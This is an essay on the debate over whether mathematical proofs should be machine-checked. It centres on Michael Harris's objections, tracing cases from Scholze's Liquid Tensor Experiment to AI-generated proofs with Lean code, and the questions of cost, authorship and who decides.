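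The Central Dogma has little to do with compulsory checking. Avigad's passage is about what it means for a proof to be correct, and it comes from an article that aims to explain how informal proofs can be reliable even though formal derivations are so long and fragile. If he is right, mathematicians' ordinary habits already catch a good many errors, which is closer to Harris's "routine matter" than to Voevodsky's alarm. Avigad also doesn't think that correctness is all that matters. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) writes that people ultimately look for understanding in mathematics, and Harris would hardly disagree. One can therefore accept the Central Dogma and still see no need for computers, or reject it and want computers to look for mistakes.

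Harris called Avigad's passage "militant but unsubstantiated". Soon afterwards he apologized for any offence and promised to justify both words. He later added a footnote to the essay withdrawing "militant" and apologizing for misrepresenting Avigad's intentions. He stands by "unsubstantiated", but only if Avigad meant to describe what mathematicians actually do rather than give a philosopher's rational reconstruction of it. This concedes a lot, because Avigad had said his account didn't depend on how mathematicians would describe their own judgments.

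### The scare over Theorem 2.5.6

Harris prefers to say that the goal of mathematics is "to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics". A heuristic, in his sense, is an informal principle that tells a mathematician what to expect. Heuristics help people find new rigorous proofs, which yield new heuristics. He illustrates this in the Central Dogma essay with an experience of his own.

Harris was looking through a new preprint when he read that a line in it contradicted "Harris's Theorem 2.5.6", from a paper he had published more than 30 years earlier. He opened the paper, found he no longer remembered what the symbols meant, and thought it would take weeks to reconstruct his reasoning. The preprint was no easier to follow, because the alarming line came after nearly 100 pages of difficult argument that relied on more than 100 publications, most of which he hadn't read.

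But one claim looked wrong to him. The preprint was about unitary representations, which are ways for a group to act on a space without changing lengths. Mathematicians classify these by parameters, and the authors had deduced that one of the parameters could be arbitrarily large. Harris knew from a basic principle that this parameter had to stay within bounds. (For example, the group of two-by-two real matrices with determinant 1 has a family of unitary representations, the complementary series, whose parameter must lie between 0 and 1 in the usual convention.) He had begun writing to one of the authors to object when he realized that they were giving a proof by contradiction. They had assumed that a representation had an undesirable property, deduced something that Theorem 2.5.6 rules out, and concluded that no representation has the property.

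In Lean, the logic of that last page would look like this:

```
example (Bad Thm : Prop) (preprint : Bad → ¬Thm) (thm : Thm) : ¬Bad :=
  fun bad => preprint bad thm
```

Here "Bad" is the statement that some representation has the undesirable property, and "Thm" is Theorem 2.5.6. The name "preprint" stands for the hundred pages showing that Bad implies that the theorem is false, and "thm" for a proof of the theorem. The second line derives a contradiction from Bad.

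Harris's story shows, as he intends, that formal derivations played no part in his panic or his recovery from it. He used his sense of what was possible to find the right line in a text he had no hope of checking in full. The same reaction would have alerted him if the authors really had believed that the parameter was unbounded. No proof assistant gives a reader this sense, and anyone who reads proofs, formal or otherwise, needs it.

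But the mistake the heuristic caught was Harris's own misreading. It made Theorem 2.5.6 plausible, but he didn't go back over the theorem's proof, and he learned nothing about whether the rest of the preprint was sound. To complete the two lines of Lean, somebody would have to supply "preprint" and "thm", which means formalizing the hundred pages, Harris's old theorem and whatever the authors had borrowed from the publications he hadn't read. That would be an enormous amount of work, and a mistake of the kind that scared Voevodsky could be anywhere in that material.

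Heuristics can also mislead. Grothendieck's idea about ∞-groupoids was excellent, but it made Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem look right to them. Other specialists had a better heuristic, the folklore about strict groupoids, which protected them from the error. A mathematician from another field who knew the published theorem but not the folklore would not have had that protection.

### How common are errors, and how much harm do they do?

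Nobody has good figures for what proportion of mathematics papers are wrong. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of published theorems whose proofs turned out to be faulty, but a list can't show how common such errors are. Counting published corrections doesn't help much either, because it misses the mistakes that nobody found or bothered to report. In a mailing-list thread to which the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson contributed, a user of the proof assistant Isabelle called Manuel described finding numerous mistakes in papers over a few years. Most were easy to fix, and people hardly cared about them. Manuel thought that reports of such mistakes usually go unpublished because the mistakes are so minor. Even when the problem was less trivial, there was only about a 50:50 chance that the authors would answer a polite email.

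This is one person's impression, but it fits Harris's view that most errors are unimportant. It also suggests that the published record understates the number of errors. Paulson, Schleicher and colleagues are much more worried, and write that the gap between how mathematicians define proof and how they use it puts the subject's status as an exact science "into peril". The gap is real, but we can't tell from it how many theorems are false.

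The mathematician David Bessis argues that false theorems do so little damage because mathematicians think in concepts. In formal logic, a single contradiction is fatal. If A and not-A are both true, then "A or B" is true because A is, and since A is also false, B must be true, whatever B is. So if mathematics were only a formal system, one false theorem ought to wreck everything. But when Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002 to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra, the forty years of work in between didn't collapse. Adding a hypothesis was enough to repair the theorem. On Bessis's account, mathematicians had used the theorem only where it made sense, and the repaired version closely resembled the old one.

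A reader objected that long-lived errors would tend to be fairly harmless however people found their proofs. If people had used the theorem in cases where it fails, they would soon have reached a contradiction and found the mistake, so an error can last forty years only if nobody uses the false part. The objection seems right to me, or at least it weakens Bessis's inference about how mathematicians think. It doesn't weaken the observation itself, which supports Harris's case.

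Some errors have done more harm. In 2009 Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a theorem they had published in *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the most selective journals, and wrote that the question should count as open. They had claimed that a certain group of symmetries of a surface is not finitely generated, meaning that no finite list of its elements produces all the others. Thomas Church, Mikhail Ershov and Andrew Putman have since proved that the group is finitely generated for surfaces with four or more holes, the opposite of the original claim.

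Symplectic geometry had a broader problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry’s Foundations* (2017), researchers rushed into the field after the mid-1980s without much shared background, and found it hard to tell which new results were completely correct. By the early 2000s, close observers could see significant errors in the field's foundations. Granville's *Accepted proofs* discusses both flawed proofs whose plan was robust enough to survive and accepted proofs that were fundamentally wrong. So Bessis's pattern is common, but mathematicians can't count on it in any particular case.

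### Two proofs that needed a closer look

Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist in Bonn, by contrast, didn't know whether one of his proofs contained an error. In December 2020 he wrote a post on Buzzard's blog challenging users of proof assistants to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved as part of their attempt to rebuild the foundations of analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem so far, but he still had some doubts about the proof and thought nobody else had dared to go through the details.

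Johan Commelin led a group that took up this challenge, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within six months they had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished in July 2022. The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions. One that made Scholze nervous concerned sizes defined as the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, which may not be in the set. For example, 0 is the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers but is not itself positive. Scholze thought that a human reader would probably have missed this problem. Fixing it took only minor changes.

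Harris can take some comfort that Scholze, one of the world's best mathematicians, turned out to be right about a proof at the limit of what he could keep in his head. But Scholze's confidence in the details came from the computer, and he had turned to it because the conversation that Harris describes hadn't taken place. He also didn't have to give up Harris's values to use it. Harris quotes Scholze as saying that he cares most about definitions.

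The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem did find a gap. Some modern number theory uses divided powers, which are substitutes for xⁿ/n! in settings where one can't divide by n!. They are elements γₙ(x) that obey the rules one would expect, such as

n! γₙ(x) = xⁿ

Crystalline cohomology, a major tool that number theorists had used for decades, depended on Norbert Roby's work from the 1960s. In December 2024 Buzzard reported that Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, who were formalizing the theory in Lean, had discovered that a key lemma in Roby's work was wrong. Buzzard wasn't worried about the tool, because he was sure that such heavy use would have exposed a real problem. Experts then found another way to prove the result the theory needed.

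Buzzard's reaction is striking because he takes errors seriously. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalls taking up Lean after realizing he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. Yet when he faced an actual gap, he reasoned much as Harris would, and he was right. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) nonetheless counts the holes his project had found in old mathematics among its unexpected consequences, and mathematicians had read this work for sixty years without the gap becoming widely known.

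The repair also took a while to be published. When one of Bessis's readers pointed out that it was still unpublished, Bessis agreed that mathematics is slow to correct its errors but maintained that their effects don't spread very far. Experts could carry on in the meantime because they knew that the theory was sound and whom to ask about it. But anyone who tried to learn the proof from Roby's paper would have found the wrong lemma with no warning about it.

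## Who would decide that proofs must be machine-checked, and does AI change the answer?

Errors like the one in Roby's paper give mathematicians a reason to check proofs by computer, but they don't settle who could require it. For Harris, this is the main issue. In his 2021 talk, he complains that people discuss automated checking in terms of truth, when the underlying question is about ethics and who has the authority to decide what mathematicians may do.

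Harris considers a comparison with medicine. If AI becomes better than radiologists at recognizing tumours, a radiologist who works without it may one day be guilty of malpractice. Someone who fails to verify strategic software with AI may even face criminal charges. Harris asks whether any of this applies to mathematics but doesn't answer. One difference is that patients can't supervise their radiologist and need a rule to protect them, whereas a wrong lemma mostly hurts other mathematicians. If there is going to be a rule, one would expect mathematicians to make it, but Harris doubts that it would happen that way.

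### The technical typist

Harris cites LaTeX as a precedent. Mathematicians used to give their manuscripts to technical typists, who were skilled at setting formulas. That job has disappeared, and mathematicians now typeset their own papers. As far as Harris can tell, publishers made the decision, the leaders of the profession acquiesced, and the professional associations mediated. He thinks the same could happen if preparing a paper for a proof checker ever becomes as easy as typing it in LaTeX. Authors would then be required to do it, and the machine would take over the painstaking part of refereeing. He calls this "speed-up" and "deskilling", terms usually applied to factory work.

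Shulman had used the LaTeX precedent six years earlier, but in his version mathematicians adopt the software first and journals then require what most authors already do. Harris offers no history of LaTeX to support his own version. If Shulman's version is closer to what happened, a rule requiring machine-checked proofs would feel like compulsion mainly to the minority who never wanted proof-checking software.

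Harris quotes Daniel Grayson, who wrote in 2017 that Voevodsky's system would bring closer the day when referees "are relieved of the tedium of checking the proofs". Harris grants that this may sound welcome, but he worries that only the author and the machine would then need to understand a proof, and he adds that these will eventually be the same individual. Buzzard had pointed out to him that most people don't know how their telephones work. Harris wonders whether the analogy is adequate. It probably isn't, because people buy a telephone to make calls, while many people read a proof to find out why the theorem is true.

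Still, few papers get a reader like Deligne, so Grayson's machine would often replace a kind of reading that doesn't happen anyway.

### Twenty million dollars

In his essay on the Central Dogma, published in Silicon Reckoner in early 2022, Harris compares formalism to religious ethics. He accepts both as personal values but not as rules for everybody. He thought money might impose the rule of formalism where argument had failed. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had just paid for a $20 million centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where Avigad works. At the opening, Hoskinson predicted that thousands of mathematicians would grow up with the centre's tools, that "more and more journals will begin following this paradigm", and that even peer review would change. He also hoped to create a "marketplace for deduction", because checking software is much the same problem as checking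 a proof.

Harris explains the danger with another of MacIntyre's ideas, that a practice has internal goods, such as understanding, but also needs external ones, such as money, to survive. A major donor can therefore push the practice towards a new standard without persuading anyone that the standard is good. Pressure from donors is a more believable route to compulsory checking than the one Voevodsky forecast, though a donor's speech is evidence only of what the donor wants. Harris was confident that human creativity would soon undermine the new paradigm.

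### The Lean users answer

Members of Lean's online chat forum had been arguing about Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, for months before he noticed and answered them there by name. Filippo Nuccio had objected to a sentence saying that "pure mathematicians" value a kind of understanding whose worth the market doesn't determine, because he thought Harris had no right to speak for all of them. Harris agreed, and noted that he had himself called the sentence "abusive and rather underhanded" eleven months before Nuccio complained. Anne Baanen pointed out that formalization, an activity, is different from formalism, a doctrine about what proofs are. Harris conceded that the name "Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism" blurs the two, and said he hadn't been able to think of a snappy title that didn't. Others had taken an earlier post as an attack on people who formalize. Harris replied that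 he had only objected to hiring machines as colleagues if the machines don't enjoy the work.

He also admitted that nobody in the chat wanted to make machine-checking compulsory, although Nuccio had found it "very nice" to imagine some authority enforcing it. This concession matters more than the others because it shows that the people who knew Lean best were not trying to impose it. Harris's complaint was therefore about certain computer scientists, the donors and the press.

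Harris denied being afraid of formalization. He said it bored him, and he expected finishing a program to be about as satisfying as weeding his garden. He was concerned about the growing power of the companies that invest most in mechanization, his broader term for handing parts of mathematics to machines. He would have been happy to use a deep learning system for his own project on representations called discrete series. Then he heard of a colleague who shared his reservations about such collaborations but couldn't voice them publicly because of a non-disclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. After that, he ruled out any dealings with "Google or its neighbors".

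Baanen asked how this dispute differed from the one between L. E. J. Brouwer and David Hilbert over formalism a century ago. Harris answered that the earlier dispute had mobilized central figures in mathematics, while formalization was a marginal concern and likely to remain one. He thought that if journals did require formalization, the rule would affect the content of mathematics as little as the rule about LaTeX, though it would interrupt people's thinking more. But he added that enormous sums from the technology industry might change who becomes a mathematician, "and then all bets are off".

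### An article nobody may formalize

AI and formal proof were central topics at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026. Harris spoke there on a panel about the Leiden Declaration, a code of ethics for AI and mathematics that he had helped write and that more than 3,300 people had endorsed. According to his August post in Silicon Reckoner, he was frustrated that speakers kept treating AI as a force of nature, when a few very rich people were deciding how to build it. He considered forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles, to show that mathematicians could still make decisions too. He did not expect to be able to enforce this, and compared himself to the Lenape, who could not enforce their treaty with William Penn.

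Thomas Hales called this idea irresponsible when he warned about bridges and airplanes. Harris replied that he was thoroughly convinced of a different danger, that formalized mathematics would accompany the development of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither man spelled out how the harm would happen. Harris doesn't explain how a formal proof in number theory would help anyone build a weapon, and his stipulation would cover only his own papers. He does have some grounds for a general suspicion. Two months earlier, in *Knowledge Collapse*, he had recalled that people invented the forerunners of today's proof languages to verify hardware and software, and that the war against Iran had blurred the line between AI firms and defence contractors.

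But the stipulation fits badly with his other views. He had told the Lean users that their pleasures were none of his business, yet the stipulation would forbid them to do something they enjoy with a published theorem. In the same June essay, for the Boston Review, he describes mathematics as a gift economy whose products don't count as mathematics unless they are freely available, which is hard to reconcile with telling people they mustn't check a theorem.

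Timothy Gowers disagreed with a different part of the Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. He asked his readers to suppose that an AI reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds there, and that an AI also autoformalizes the solutions, or translates them into formal proofs, so that nobody seriously doubts them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for, he argued. Hales agreed, and both cited the counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a result whose legitimate author is an AI.

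Harris thinks an author has to intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he recalls that courts spent decades assigning blame for the gas leak at Bhopal and that nobody suggested blaming the tank. But he then says his analysis is beside the point, because authorship is a social convention and people will settle the matter "by political means".

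He may well be right about authorship. But in the situation Gowers describes, readers no longer have anyone they can question about the proof, and a convention about whose name goes on the paper doesn't give them someone to ask. They would need some other reason to believe the proof.

### What happens when a machine writes the proof

Andrew Blumberg, who helped to create First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI, told Harris for the June essay that mathematicians care about their reputations, so colleagues tend to assume that they offer a proof in good faith. Machines have no such constraint and can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs". Voevodsky had complained that readers relied too much on an author's good name. An AI has no good name to rely on, which weakens the informal system that Harris defends.

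The journalist Kevin Hartnett has argued that the volume of AI proofs will make machine checking unavoidable. Harris likewise writes that peer reviewers can't keep up with a flood of superficially plausible papers, and that some people therefore want every submission to include a version a machine can check. He objects that nobody would know whether the formal version expresses the same understanding as the readable one. He also finds it absurd to turn mathematics into a dialogue between language models.

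On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Voevodsky had worried about errors spreading in this way, although this one came to light within a day rather than after six or seven years. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but the three withdrawn ones did not. Three withdrawals are too few to compare the manuscripts with and without Lean code, but a wrong sign is the kind of error a proof assistant catches.

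Harris's question about the formal version turned out to matter in practice. Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, comes with a formal proof of its Corollary 5.4 rather than its main theorem. A Mastodon commenter, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, the subject on which Kapranov and Voevodsky had made an error, also omits the main theorem.

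Even when the code appears to state the right theorem, it may not. Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be positive fixes this. Anyone who knows Lean would spot the error quickly, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of the finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

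People still have to read and understand the statement and its definitions, but no longer the whole proof. With enough care, they can establish that the formal and informal versions state the same theorem. Harris was asking for more than that, because two proofs of the same theorem can teach a reader very different things.

### Cheap proofs and who supplies them

Shulman thought the labour involved would hold formalization back for about a century. AI has since removed much of that labour. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in autumn 2025. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using AI to formalize their work, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about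 36 hours. Their formalization of a theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg about fluid flow took roughly 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines of code.

Some of what Harris wrote in 2022 no longer applies. If an author leaves formalization to an AI, it needn't bore them or interrupt their thinking, and it can even help them think. Taylor says that a paper of more than 100 pages in his field, partial differential equations, usually divides into five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. He uses formal proofs as "checkpoints" so that he and his co-authors can take bigger risks. Harris had said that a new rule would need to offer a benefit by the standards mathematicians already have, and this is such a benefit.

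But the low price makes his worry about power more serious. Taylor's instructions are for mathematicians with a subscription to a frontier AI model, whereas LaTeX is free and runs on any laptop. A journal that required formal proofs today would in effect force most authors to buy a service from an AI company or do a great deal of work by hand, and Harris won't deal with such companies. Checking other people's formal proofs can also require an expensive computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. According to Xena, he could compile the code only after the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

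Harris also objects to how the companies acquire mathematicians' expertise, and making formalization easier does not address that objection. In January 2026 the firm Handshake AI offered members of his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize research papers. In the Boston Review he calls this alienated labour, because the results would belong to the company that commissioned the project, whose name the mathematicians might never learn.

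Some of the people who have done most to promote formalization now side with Harris on understanding. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they would like almost every theorem to have a formal proof, but they fear that haste will do lasting damage. They write that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". Their example is the company Math, Inc., which used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again. Harris had once described Avigad's position as one with Hoskinson's $20 million behind it, but the money evidently hasn't made Avigad want formalization whatever the consequences.

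The same article describes a case close to what Harris feared in 2021. OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Avigad and colleagues call the ordinary-language proof mostly incomprehensible, yet there is little doubt that the result is correct, because it came with a Lean proof. Mathematicians know the theorem is true but have learned much less from it than they wanted. Without the Lean proof, though, they would have had the same text and far less reason to believe it.

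Mathematicians have begun to organize over who decides. In October 2026, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice" and that subject experts guide the libraries, but its recommendations are not binding. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the recommendations of an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study for its October release. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI nevertheless published while some of the formalizations were incomplete, which left readers to work out which ones.
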